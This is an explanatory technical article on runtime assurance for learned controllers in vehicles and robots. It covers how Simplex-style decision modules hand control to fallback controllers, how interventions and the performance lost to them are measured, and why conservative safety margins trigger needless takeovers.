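# Performance cost and conservatism of runtime assurance for learned controllers

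## What does a runtime assurance system do to a learned controller?

Runtime assurance is a method for safely operating a vehicle or robot whose control software has not been proved safe. A controller is the program that reads a machine's sensors many times a second and sends commands to its motors, brakes or rudders. A learned controller is one produced by machine learning, usually by training a neural network. Learned controllers can outperform conventional ones, but they fail in ways that are hard to rule out beforehand. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the reasons: the world differs from the training data, small malicious changes to an input can flip a network's output, and the hardware that runs the network has unpredictable delays. Commercial aviation requires evidence of safety against any failure more likely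 than one in a billion flight hours. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that neural networks are often too complex for rigorous guarantees.

A runtime assurance system therefore protects the machine without proving that the learned controller is safe. The learned controller steers by default, but a simpler program that engineers trust, the fallback controller, can take over. (Papers also call it the backup, baseline, safety or high-assurance controller.) Often the fallback does little more than stop the machine. A decision module determines at every step which controller's command reaches the machine. The version that switches outright from one controller to the other is called the Simplex architecture. It dates from the 1990s and is still the standard proposal. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*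 (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the runtime layer of a plan for autonomous vehicles and drones.

Runtime assurance already protects human pilots in the automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) that the US Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A neural network can take the pilot's place in the same design because the safety argument depends only on the fallback and the decision module. Engineers can therefore retrain the network without repeating the verification. However, the limits have to hold for the worst controller anyone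 might plug in, and a good controller must work within those same limits.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Programmers who can verify a slow sorting routine but not a fast one can still use the fast one if a checker confirms that its output is in order and the slow routine takes over when the output is wrong or late. A moving machine is harder to protect because nobody can inspect the result of a steering command and then undo the command. Sha therefore proposes checking the state each command would lead to. The system rejects the command if that state might be unstable and accepts it otherwise.

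### One control cycle

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a ground rover whose fallback controller brakes as hard as it can. At speed v, with maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. The fallback can prevent a collision if it takes over while this stopping distance is still shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle.

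In an invented example, the rover is moving at 2 metres per second, can brake or accelerate at 1 metre per second squared, and is 2.3 metres from an obstacle. It would need 2 metres to stop. Each control cycle lasts a tenth of a second.

The cycle begins when the learned controller reads the current state and proposes a command, such as full acceleration. The decision module holds the command back and predicts that it would leave the rover travelling at 2.1 metres per second at the end of the cycle, with 2.095 metres of clear ground left. The rover needs 2.205 metres to stop from that speed, which is more than it would have. The decision module therefore discards the command and sends the fallback's braking command to the wheels instead, which counts as one intervention.

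If the learned controller had proposed holding its speed, the predicted state would have been 2 metres per second with 2.1 metres left, and the runtime assurance system would have passed the command through unchanged. In the next cycle, the same proposal would lead to a state with 1.9 metres of clear ground and a stopping distance of 2 metres, so the system would brake. The rover would brake sharply while still 2.1 metres from the nearest obstacle.

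Real decision modules differ mainly in how they predict. Phan and colleagues describe three methods for a single time step. If the machine's behaviour is predictable enough, the module simulates one step, as above. If it is uncertain, the module computes the reachable set, which is every state the machine could enter in that time, and rejects the command if the fallback could not recover from one of those states. The method that requires the least computation ignores the proposed command. Designers shrink the permitted region by the furthest the state could move in one step, and the fallback takes over whenever the machine is outside the smaller region. In the rover example, this method would have rejected the steady speed as well as the acceleration.

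For complicated machines, engineers may be unable to write a formula for the states the fallback can handle. The decision module can instead check by simulating the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues require that the simulated machine break no safety rule along the way and that, by the end of the prediction horizon (the length of time simulated), it has reached a condition it can maintain indefinitely. For a car, that condition is being stopped in a safe place. For a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in flight, designers use a circle it can keep flying.

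### Safe states and recoverable states

The safe set is the set of states that break no safety rule at this moment. For a car near a wall, it contains every state in which the car is not touching the wall. Hobbs and colleagues point out that being in the safe set guarantees little about what happens next, since it includes a car two feet from the wall and moving at 100 miles an hour.

The recoverable set is smaller, containing only the states from which the fallback controller can keep the machine safe from then on. Phan and colleagues define it as the largest set R that contains no unsafe states and that the machine cannot leave in one step under the fallback. Because the same condition applies after every step, a machine that starts in R stays there as long as the fallback is in control. In symbols, with f for the machine's dynamics, β for the fallback's control law and U for the set of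 unsafe states, R ∩ U is empty and s ∈ R implies f(s, β(s)) ∈ R.

(The vocabulary is a trap for anyone who goes on to the literature. Hobbs and colleagues call the larger set the constraint set and reserve "safe set" for the smaller one, while *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) speaks of admissible and recoverable states.)

The system has to switch to the fallback at the edge of the recoverable set. Past that edge, it may still be in the safe set, but the fallback can no longer keep it there. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slide summary of a 2001 paper by Sha, gives the example of a driver who tries to stop just before the car hits a wall, which is too late to prevent the collision.

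Hobbs and colleagues calculate the exact boundary of the recoverable states for a simple case, a spacecraft moving in a straight line towards an object. If its thrusters can change its speed by at most one unit per unit of time, the highest recoverable approach speed at distance d is √(2d). This is 4 at eight units away and 2 at two units away. A fixed keep-out distance cannot reproduce this limit, because a slower spacecraft can safely come closer.

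The recoverable set also depends on the fallback. If the rover's fallback can swerve as well as brake, it can recover from some states that braking alone cannot. The largest recoverable set that any controller could achieve is called the viability kernel, and a crude fallback's recoverable set may be much smaller. In practice, designers place the switching boundary, the limit at which the decision module takes control, somewhat inside the fallback's recoverable set because their models and sensors are imperfect.

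### Switching, blending and filtering

With switching, either the learned controller or the fallback controls the machine, but never both at once. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) expresses this as a weighted sum of their commands. In normal operation, the learned controller has a weight of 1 and the fallback has a weight of 0, and these weights swap when the fallback takes over.

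Blending lets the weights take intermediate values, so the fallback's share of control grows as the machine nears the boundary. This makes the change of control more gradual, which matters in devices such as pacemakers that are sensitive to very small changes in control.

A safety filter looks for the safe command closest to the learned controller's proposal, instead of handing over control outright. If the proposal is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged. Hobbs and colleagues say these filters produce smooth output but require more computation and a more complicated design.

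### Where performance is lost

The most visible loss is time spent under a slower controller. *Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical safety controller for a self-driving car, which might reduce speed, apply the brakes or call on the driver to take over. Once the danger has passed, any further time under this controller only delays the trip. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) notes that verification methods tend to underestimate the set of recoverable states, so the safety controller takes over more often than it needs to.

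A second loss comes from manoeuvres that the system never allows. However skilled the learned controller is, it can operate only within the fallback's recoverable set. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight-control software is new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

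How much this confinement reduces performance is debatable. According to Foo's summary, the high-performance controller generally has a smaller stable range than the fallback, so the fallback's limits do not restrict it. That is plausible when engineers have designed the fallback to stabilise the machine from as many states as possible, but much less so when the fallback only brakes. A learned controller that can steer round an obstacle at speed will issue commands that lead to states from which braking alone would end in a crash, and the decision module will block those commands every time.

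Switching between controllers also does damage. Commands jump when a system switches abruptly, especially when it switches back and forth in quick succession. Hobbs and colleagues mention worn actuators, interruptions to on-board equipment and uncomfortable passengers. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each would be stable alone. A system that returns control to the learned controller at the first opportunity spends less time running slowly under the fallback, but may switch more often.

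A runtime assurance system that intervenes needlessly can reduce safety as well as performance, because its users may switch it off. Engineers writing the requirements for Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

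### Leaving the fallback in charge

Conservatism and lost performance were minor concerns for the first Simplex systems, which were meant to make control software safer to upgrade. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that refused a proven process improvement because the last attempt to modify the code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars. Under Simplex, the new software would first run alongside the old, with its output monitored but unused. Once that output had settled, the new program would take over. If the changeover failed, the system would return to the old program and abandon the upgrade. In a demonstration, audience members inserted bugs into the software that was balancing an inverted pendulum, and the pendulum remained as well controlled as before. *The simplex architecture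 for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the architecture to a deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing.

In that setting it made sense to leave the trusted controller in charge once it had taken over. The old program had already been running the plant and could continue, while the new one had a bug that a programmer needed to find before anyone tried it again. Phan and colleagues describe the traditional fallback as staying in control "forever", and Luo and colleagues say much the same, with some exceptions. Auto GCAS, by contrast, returns the aircraft to the pilot as soon as the flight path is clear of the terrain.

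Learned controllers weaken both parts of this reasoning. Their mistakes are often sporadic, so a network may give a wrong output in an unfamiliar state but perform well before and after. The fallback is seldom an earlier controller that worked, and it may only be able to stop the machine. If a network proposes one bad command two minutes into a twenty-minute delivery run, a permanent takeover gives up the network's performance for the other eighteen minutes, and if the fallback can only brake, the parcel never arrives. More recent designs therefore have the decision module also decide when to return control to the network. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) has the module switch to the fallback when the learned controller's commands may be unsafe and switch back when the machine is safe and stable. Even then, Phan and colleagues see little sense in returning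 control to an uncorrected network, because it may well make the same mistake again.

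## How are interventions and lost performance measured?

When a runtime assurance system can hand control back to the learned controller, counting takeovers is not enough to measure the lost performance. In an hour's driving, ten half-second takeovers last five seconds in total, while a single takeover can last 30 minutes. Researchers therefore record several quantities, and which system looks better often depends on the quantity used.

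### Counting and timing takeovers

Utilisation is the share of time or control steps in which the learned controller is in charge. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) reports it as a percentage of the whole run for simulated cars and aircraft. At 90% utilisation, the fallback has control for the other 10%, but the figure doesn't show whether that was one long stretch or many short ones.

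Researchers count the number of interventions per run in different ways. Some count each takeover once, however long it lasts, while others count every control step at which the runtime assurance system changed the command. On a robot that receives 20 commands a second, a three-second takeover is one intervention by the first method and 60 by the second.

The duration of each intervention matters as much as the number of interventions. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) drove a delivery robot round circular tracks and deliberately introduced faults. With one fallback and a fixed prediction horizon, they recorded 11 interventions averaging 3.2 seconds on a circle with a two-metre radius. On a tighter circle, where recovery was harder, they recorded 4 averaging 12.7 seconds. The fallback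 was therefore in control for about 35 seconds in the first test and 51 in the second. Some designs also impose a dwell time, a minimum period for which the fallback stays in control. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, the dwell time was 12.45 seconds, so even a momentary error by the network would put the fallback in control for at least that long.

### The size of a correction and the room left

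Utilisation is less informative for a safety filter, because the filter may change a command by 1% or reverse it. Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring the size of the difference between the proposed command and the one that reaches the machine, or adding up that difference over time.

*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) uses four measures of a safety filter's interventions. The correction at step k, c_k, is the proposed command minus the command sent, and the total magnitude for a run is √(Σ‖c_k‖²). The number of corrections is the number of steps at which the magnitude of c_k exceeds a set fraction of the magnitude of the command sent, 10% in the paper's tests. The other two measures are the largest single correction and how quickly the commands change, which rises when the machine jerks back and forth at a limit.

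In one experiment, a small drone flew under a conventional controller on a path that would have broken its position and speed limits. A filter that minimised only the next correction intervened at 76 of 497 steps, while one that minimised corrections over the next ten steps intervened at 194. The second filter's corrections were about a third smaller in total (2.03 against 2.96), and its commands changed far less abruptly. Counting interventions would therefore favour the first filter, even though the second is the better choice for smooth flight.

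Another measure is the distance from the safety limit at the moment of switching. A large distance suggests that the system is too cautious, but the fallback may need some of that room. Jäger and colleagues required their robot to stay within 1 metre of its path. In simulations with two fallbacks available, the system switched at an average of 0.44 metres from the path, which left 0.56 metres before the limit. The robot kept drifting after the switch, and in the worst run it reached 0.97 metres. The closest approach to the limit should therefore be reported along with the distance at switching. For moving obstacles, Miller and colleagues use the minimum time to collision during the run.

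All these quantities describe the safeguard's activity, whereas task measures describe how well the machine does its job: average speed, tracking error (the distance from the intended path), the share of goals reached, fuel used, or the total reward engineers assign to a run. Utilisation is at best a stand-in for task measures, since Miller and colleagues found with aircraft models that utilisation could change greatly while task performance barely changed.

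### A first estimate of the loss

A simple formula connects takeovers to task performance:

J = (1 − f)·J_L + f·J_F

Here J is the average performance of the protected machine, J_L is its performance under the learned controller, and J_F is its performance under the fallback. The fraction f is the intervention rate multiplied by the mean intervention duration, so utilisation is 1 − f.

Suppose a robot averages 1.5 metres per second under its network and 0.5 under its fallback. Twelve interventions an hour, each lasting 30 seconds, take up 360 of 3,600 seconds, so f is 0.1. The estimated average speed is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.4 metres per second. The loss is f·(J_L − J_F), or 0.1 metres per second. Engineers could halve it by halving the number of interventions, their length, or the speed gap between the two controllers.

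The formula assumes that performance adds up second by second, but some interventions ruin the whole task. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a six-rotor drone whose fallback cuts the motors and opens a parachute. If the parachute opens just before the end of a flight, f is close to zero, but the mission has failed. A fallback that only brakes can do similar damage if it interrupts an overtaking manoeuvre and the car has to start again.

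It also assumes that the learned controller performs as well after an interruption as before. A network trained mostly on smooth driving may handle a standing start beside an obstacle badly. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026), a learned planner steered a ball through a simulated maze, with braking as the fallback. The planner made a new plan after each brake. Even so, with one of the filters, 61% of the runs that had a reachable goal ended with the ball neither at the goal nor touching anything after 60 actions, which an average of planner speed and braking speed would not have predicted.

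Finally, interventions cluster in difficult situations, where the learned controller would probably have done worse than its average. The formula gives a useful first estimate, but measuring the protected machine's performance requires complete runs.

### Three comparisons

Lost performance is the difference between what the machine achieved and what it would have achieved under another controller. The obvious comparison is the learned controller without protection, but it may crash. A second is the fallback controller alone, which operators would often have to use if no safeguard were available. A third is the best controller that is always safe.

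An invented warehouse robot shows how much the choice matters. These are its results for a ten-hour shift:

| Controller | Deliveries | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller, unprotected | 200 | 2 |
| Fallback alone | 80 | 0 |
| Best always-safe controller | 160 | 0 |
| Runtime assurance system | 150 | 0 |

The runtime assurance system makes a quarter fewer deliveries than the unprotected network, nearly twice as many as the fallback alone, and about 6% fewer than the best safe controller. The third comparison also separates the 50 deliveries lost relative to the unprotected network into 40 that any controller must give up to never collide and 10 that a better design could recover.

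The unprotected robot makes 200 deliveries only if it keeps working after a collision. If each collision instead puts it out of service for two hours, it makes only 120, and the 25% loss from runtime assurance becomes a 25% gain.

Mootz and colleagues end a run at the first contact, so crashes count against their unprotected planner. It reached 72% of the reachable goals, and 48% of all runs ended against a wall or a block. With the filter that so often left the ball stranded, the planner reached 39% of the reachable goals. With another filter, which has its own image-processing network trained only to recognise danger, it still reached 72%, and contacts fell to about 7%.

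Comparison with an unprotected controller can also overstate a safeguard's benefit. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested spacecraft-docking networks with the safeguard on and off. One group of networks, trained with the safeguard on, docked successfully 92% of the time with it and 34% without it. Some of these networks had come to depend on the safeguard, so the gap overstates what it would add to a network that had learned to dock unaided.

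The best safe controller is the most informative comparison but the hardest to obtain. Miller and colleagues define a narrower version, the rule for switching between two given controllers that earns the most reward without ever letting the machine enter an unsafe state. They search for it with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards. Their penalty for an unsafe state is too large for any other reward to offset, so the highest-scoring rule must be safe if any safe rule exists. Training does not always find that rule. In two of their five scenarios, a conventional decision module had no safety violations in the tests and achieved higher utilisation than the trained one.

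### Necessary and needless interventions

An intervention is necessary if the machine would have broken a safety rule without it, and needless otherwise. Needless interventions are the most direct sign of conservatism, the extent to which a system forbids safe behaviour.

A log of the protected run cannot show whether an intervention was necessary, because the intervention prevented the outcome that would have shown it. If the safeguard brakes a rover in front of a wall, the log does not show whether the network was about to turn. To find out, someone has to replay the run with the safeguard switched off.

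In a simulator, it is fairly easy to check whether an intervention was needed. Lazarus and colleagues flew their drone with and without the safeguard, using the same random seeds so that the winds were the same. They sorted the flights by whether the parachute opened and whether the drone left its permitted airspace. An opening was needless if the drone also stayed inside in the same wind without the safeguard, even though the flight with the parachute looks like a success.

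An event on a public road cannot be rerun to see what would have happened without an intervention. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (2025), on automatic emergency braking, counts an intervention as correct if a collision would have occurred without it, and states that this can only be approximated. Its replay assumes that the driver would have kept to the intended path and that other road users would have moved exactly as they did.

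The second assumption can fail. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes replays of moments when a human operator took over from a self-driving car. In one, the software would have slowed for a pedestrian, but the operator's takeover made slowing unnecessary, so the car behind did not slow either. A replay that keeps the car behind on its recorded path may produce a rear-end collision, although that car's driver would probably have braked. This would make a needless takeover look necessary.

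The replay also requires a choice of which controller steers after the disputed action. Mootz and colleagues apply the brake at that point, so an action counts as safe only if the fallback could still have recovered. The alternative is to leave the learned controller in charge. An example from Miller and colleagues shows that the two tests can give opposite results. A machine has two safe positions, A and B. The fallback can hold it at A but would crash it from B, while the other controller can move it between A and B forever without crashing. A decision module that keeps the machine within the fallback's recoverable set blocks every move to B, so utilisation is zero. Every intervention is necessary by the first test and needless by the second. The first test fits the safety argument, which cannot rely on an unproved controller, but the second shows how much performance the protection gave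 up.

Even with agreed labels, the rate of mistaken refusals depends on whether it is measured as a share of all safe actions or of all refused actions. Mootz and colleagues set their filters to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. Their best filter then refused 16% of safe actions. Because only about 17% of the actions in their data were dangerous, safe actions made up roughly 45% of everything it refused.

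Aviation has standard measures of the benefit and nuisance of collision avoidance systems, but work on learned controllers has no equivalent. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes the measure of benefit, the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A near collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Evaluators measure nuisance by how often the system raises an alert in encounters that were never dangerous.

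### Why rates from different papers cannot be averaged

Interventions are hard to compare across papers partly because the papers use different units. Mootz and colleagues report the share of runs in which the fallback acted at least once, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report the number of corrected steps, and Jäger and colleagues report the number of takeovers. Converting between these units requires run lengths and durations that papers often omit.

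The larger problem is that experimenters decide how much danger the system faces. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues kept only simulated starting points from which the unprotected controller broke its limits at least five times. Lazarus and colleagues set the wind so that the unprotected drone left its airspace on about a quarter of flights. Jäger and colleagues injected between five and ten faults per setting on their circular tracks, so the number of interventions largely reflects the number of faults. When the same robot drove an urban route under a neural network with no injected faults, they counted about one intervention per run, none lasting much more than a second. They excluded takeovers at the start and end of the route, which they attributed to discontinuities there. Averaging the results with and without injected faults would not represent either condition.

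Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable than comparisons across experiments, provided both methods face the same conditions. Hamilton and colleagues used the original code to try to replicate published studies of safe training methods. In some studies, the safe method had easier starting conditions than the ordinary method, or only its settings had been tuned. Once they corrected for such differences, almost all the claimed improvement disappeared.

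## Why do fallbacks take over before they are needed?

Needless interventions usually come from a decision module that is working as designed. It blocks many safe actions for four reasons. The fallback cannot recover from some states that a better controller could handle. Engineers can prove only part of what the fallback can do. They also add safety margins for delays and for errors in the model and sensors. Finally, the decision module checks whether the fallback could keep the machine safe, so it can block actions that the learned controller would have completed safely. Faster computers help with some of these problems but hardly at all with others.

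### A weak fallback

A weaker fallback has a smaller recoverable set. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) compared two safety controllers for a simulated small racing car travelling at more than 6 metres per second. A controller trained for the task kept the car on the track from 76.87% of the starting states, while a planner that tried random variations of the controls did so from 69.38%. A runtime assurance system would have about a tenth fewer states to work in with the planner as its fallback than with the trained controller.

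A system can also keep several fallbacks and accept a command if any one of them could recover from the result. Hobbs and colleagues describe the F-16's Auto GCAS, which has a single recovery manoeuvre, and a related system for avoiding other aircraft, which considers nine. In simulations, Jäger and colleagues added a slower fallback with a larger recoverable set to a delivery robot that already had a fast one. This let the main controller drift about five centimetres further from the path, on average, before a fallback took over.

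A stronger fallback can be harder to verify. Jäger and colleagues chose a simple steering law for their fallbacks because a more complicated one would have enlarged the approximation errors in the proof. A more capable fallback may therefore be proved to recover from fewer states than a simple one, even if it can actually recover from more.

### Boxes around curves

Engineers rarely know the recoverable set exactly. To test whether a group of states belongs to it, they compute the reachable set under the fallback and check that it contains nothing unsafe and ends somewhere they have already proved safe. The true reachable set usually has an awkward shape, so the software encloses it in a simpler one, often a box. For the proof to be valid, the box must contain every state the machine could reach, but it will also contain some states the machine could not reach. If one of those is unsafe,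 the test fails and the whole group is excluded from the permitted region.

The error can grow at every step. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026), a paper on computing such enclosures, uses a classic example in which a square of possible states rotates without changing size. (The position and speed of a weight on a frictionless spring behave like this.) The square is 0.1 wide. After an eighth of a turn it stands at 45 degrees, and the smallest upright box around it is 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14, wide. The software begins the next step from that box, including corners that the machine could never occupy. The box grows by the same factor each time, and after a full turn its width is

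0.1 × (√2)⁸ = 1.6

The true square is still 0.1 wide. The growth of the box around it is called the wrapping effect. A decision module that relied on the final box would brake for an obstacle the machine would have missed comfortably.

Curved sets cause trouble even in a single step. In another example from the same paper, the possible states lie along the arc y = x², from x = −1 to x = 1. Any convex shape (one without dents) that contains both ends of the arc must also contain the point halfway between them, which is about 0.62 from the nearest real state. Using more boxes can fix this, though more precise arithmetic cannot. The paper's method covers the arc with 213 boxes at a tolerance of 0.3 and 46,421 at 0.02. Better shapes also help. For the rotating square, software that tracks the square's orientation needs 85 boxes at every stage of the turn. Jäger and colleagues use Taylor models,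 which follow a curved set with a polynomial and put a box only around the remaining error.

Maderbacher and colleagues measured how the coarseness of safety proofs affected how often interventions occurred in a simulated racing car. Whenever the car was about to leave the region they had proved safe, their system tried to prove that a patch of states around the car's predicted position was safe too. Larger patches meant fewer proofs, but more of the attempts failed. As the patch size increased from 0.25 to 1, interventions over 15,000 control cycles rose from 123 to 268. The car and its fallback were the same throughout, so the difference came from the proofs.

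A poor approximation of which states are safe can leave no permitted states. Feng and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate how close each state would come to failure, put a statistical bound on the network's error, and accepted only states whose estimate exceeded that bound. They tested this on a simulated drone that had to avoid a floor and a ceiling for 1.2 seconds. By exact calculation, 26.22% of the states were safe, and the method certified 24.62%. Another network, trained on roughly a thousand times as many examples but without the equation that defines the exact answer, was so unreliable that no states passed, and a decision module built on it would never let the learned controller act.

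However, the certificate is statistical and allows up to one in a thousand certified states to be unsafe. Exact calculations also become impractical beyond five or six state variables, so nobody knows how many safe states the method missed for the seven-variable racing car, where it certified 76.08% of states.

### Allowances for error and delay

Even an exact calculation is only as accurate as the model it uses. Suppose a car is 12 metres from an obstacle and its fallback controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. A car travelling at speed v with deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a), so the highest speed from which this car can stop in time is √(2 × 5 × 12), or about 10.95 metres per second.

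The road may be damp, however, and the brakes take a moment to respond. Cautious engineers might assume braking of only 4 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.2 seconds, during which the car keeps its speed. The condition for stopping in time becomes

0.2v + v²/8 ≤ 12

which lowers the highest permitted speed to about 9.03 metres per second, a loss of 18%. If the brakes turn out to work as well as in the first calculation, the car stops from that speed in 8.2 metres and leaves 3.8 metres unused.

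The engineers could recover some of the lost speed by removing either the uncertainty about grip or the delay. If a sensor confirmed that the road had full grip, they could go back to assuming braking of 5 metres per second squared, and the limit would rise to 10 metres per second even with the delay. Removing the delay but keeping the cautious braking figure would raise it to 9.80 metres per second. But if the distance sensor might read half a metre too long, the engineers can count on only 11.5 metres, and the limit falls to 8.82 metres per second.

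Noisy measurements can also trigger false alarms directly. The decision module of Jäger and colleagues estimates how sharply the path bends by fitting a circle to nearby waypoints. Using few waypoints captured sharp bends accurately but let noise trigger needless interventions, while using many smoothed out the noise but could miss a sudden bend, which is more dangerous. They used the larger number on the physical robot, but behaviour missing from their model still forced them to predict further ahead than the theory required. The small racing car in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) switches to the fallback if its reachable set touches an obstacle or an opponent's reachable set, so greater uncertainty about either car makes it switch earlier.

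Taking over early does not reduce performance if the main controller would have turned away by then anyway. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they reached their comfort threshold. The designers of Auto GCAS concluded that a takeover with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not be a nuisance. They had this leeway because human pilots keep a margin of their own. A learned controller may not keep one, so any unnecessary allowance in the fallback's timing can reduce its performance.

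### A cost without interventions

Suppose the same car drives a kilometre through fog in which it can see only 12 metres ahead. Its engineers want to avoid sudden braking, so they cap the network's speed just below 9.03 metres per second. No obstacle appears and the fallback never takes over. Utilisation is 100%, but the trip takes about 111 seconds instead of the 91 that the car's actual braking ability would have allowed.

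The formula J = (1 − f)·J_L + f·J_F shows no loss here because f is zero and J_L is the network's performance with the cap already in place. Detecting the loss requires a comparison with the same network without the cap, or with the best controller that is always safe. A low intervention rate may therefore mean that the boundary is generous, or that the learned controller keeps well away from a tight one. Hobbs and colleagues suggest measuring the size of the safe region as well as counting activations, which would help distinguish these cases.

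Keeping clear of the boundary can be slower than reaching it and switching to the fallback. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) tests this with a drone that has to fly past an obstacle of uncertain size as quickly as possible. A safety filter based on a fallback manoeuvre steered the drone on a wide detour. A supervisor that followed the fast plan and then switched once to the fallback was also safe in all 20 trials. The filter averaged 6.72 on the timed task, about 29% worse than the supervisor's 5.21. The filter intervened less abruptly, so comparing the two on abruptness alone would have favoured the slower method.

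### When braking fails and continuing works

A car travelling at 25 metres per second is overtaking a lorry travelling at 20. The car can pull in ahead after gaining another 10 metres on the lorry, or drop back 20 metres and pull in behind. An oncoming car, also travelling at 25 metres per second, is 130 metres away.

If the network carries on, it can pull in after 2 seconds. By then the two cars will have covered 100 of the 130 metres that separated them, leaving a gap of 30. The fallback would instead brake at 5 metres per second squared and pull in behind the lorry. Dropping back 20 metres would take 4 seconds, in which the car would travel 60 metres and the oncoming car 100. Together that is 160 metres, more than the 130 available, so they would collide.

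A standard decision module checks only the fallback's manoeuvre, so it would never let the car get into this position. It would abort the overtake about half a second earlier, at the last moment when dropping back still worked, so even a network that drove flawlessly would never complete this pass.

*Policy Library CBF* (2026) calls the problem "safety evaluation on backup". (A CBF, or control barrier function, is a formula that safety filters use to keep a machine within a safe region.) It adds the learned controller's own predicted path to the list of manoeuvres the filter checks. If that path qualifies and the filter selects it, the controller's command goes through unchanged. The weakness is that the controller may not follow this prediction, especially if it steers by camera images that are hard to simulate.

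The gatekeeper method in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) instead takes a planned path and tests many moments for switching from it to a fallback. For the overtaking car, switching immediately would fail, but following the plan for two seconds, pulling in ahead of the lorry and then braking would pass. The system commits to a plan that passes and keeps to it unless a later proposal also passes. It therefore doesn't have to rely on the network for those two seconds, but it needs a whole planned path, and many learned controllers produce only the next command.

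A fallback that could finish an overtake would also solve the problem, but engineers would have to prove that it was safe in traffic, and they added a fallback because this was hard to prove for the network. With a simpler fallback, the switching rule itself reduces performance, and Miller and colleagues have proved that switching at the edge of the recoverable set can be suboptimal.

### What better computation can recover

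Maderbacher and colleagues give a small example that distinguishes the limits of a proof from the limits of the fallback itself. A quantity x must stay between −3 and 8, and performance improves as x rises. The initial proof covers only the range the fallback visits from its starting position, which is −1 to 2. When the main controller would move x to 4, a further proof shows that the fallback could recover from there, and the permitted range grows. No such proof is possible at 6, because the fallback would let x rise past 8, so the system repairs the fallback by giving it two downward commands for that state. One more repair extends the range to 8. Of the six units gained, two came from extra computation on the original fallback and four from changing it.

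Decision modules can look up a set that engineers computed at design time, or calculate from the current state while the machine is running. The choice affects the four causes of early takeover differently:

| Cause | Precomputed check | Check while running | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak fallback | Cannot go beyond what the fallback can do | Same limit, unless the system also repairs the fallback | A better fallback, or several |
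| Approximation | Has hours for fine detail, but must cover every situation | Covers only the present situation, but has milliseconds | Better computation |
| Error and delay | Assumes the worst expected conditions | Can use current measurements, but adds computing delay | Better models, sensors and hardware |
| Rule that considers only the fallback | Usually has no access to the learned controller's plan | Can check the plan itself | A different rule |

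Precomputed sets tend to have simple shapes that are quick to look up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a weight on a damped spring whose position and speed must both stay between −1 and 1. They find an ellipse of states from which the controller is certain to keep the weight within those limits. By area, the ellipse contains only about three-quarters of the states from which the controller does so. Simulating the controller from the current state can find the others. The gain can be much larger on harder problems. In *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015) combined a precomputed set with reachability calculations at run time for an inverted pendulum. The usable region was 227% larger than with the earlier approach.

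Simulating further ahead enlarges the permitted region because the fallback has longer to reach a known safe state. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that with a horizon of zero, only the known safe states remain. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise and model errors, so larger safety margins may cancel some of the gain. Simulation can also miss unsafe behavior. *SafeSpace* (2026), which enlarges small known safe sets in this way, checks the simulated path only at separate moments and acknowledges that this relaxes the original condition. A path could in principle cross a limit between two checks.

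At design time, Jäger and colleagues compute a separate recoverable set for each narrow range of path curvature, which takes about 100 minutes for each fallback. While the robot is moving, the decision module keeps only the states that are recoverable on the bends just ahead. A single set for all paths would have to leave out any state that is unrecoverable on even one possible bend, including bends nowhere near the robot. The module's calculations took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, within a 50-millisecond control cycle.
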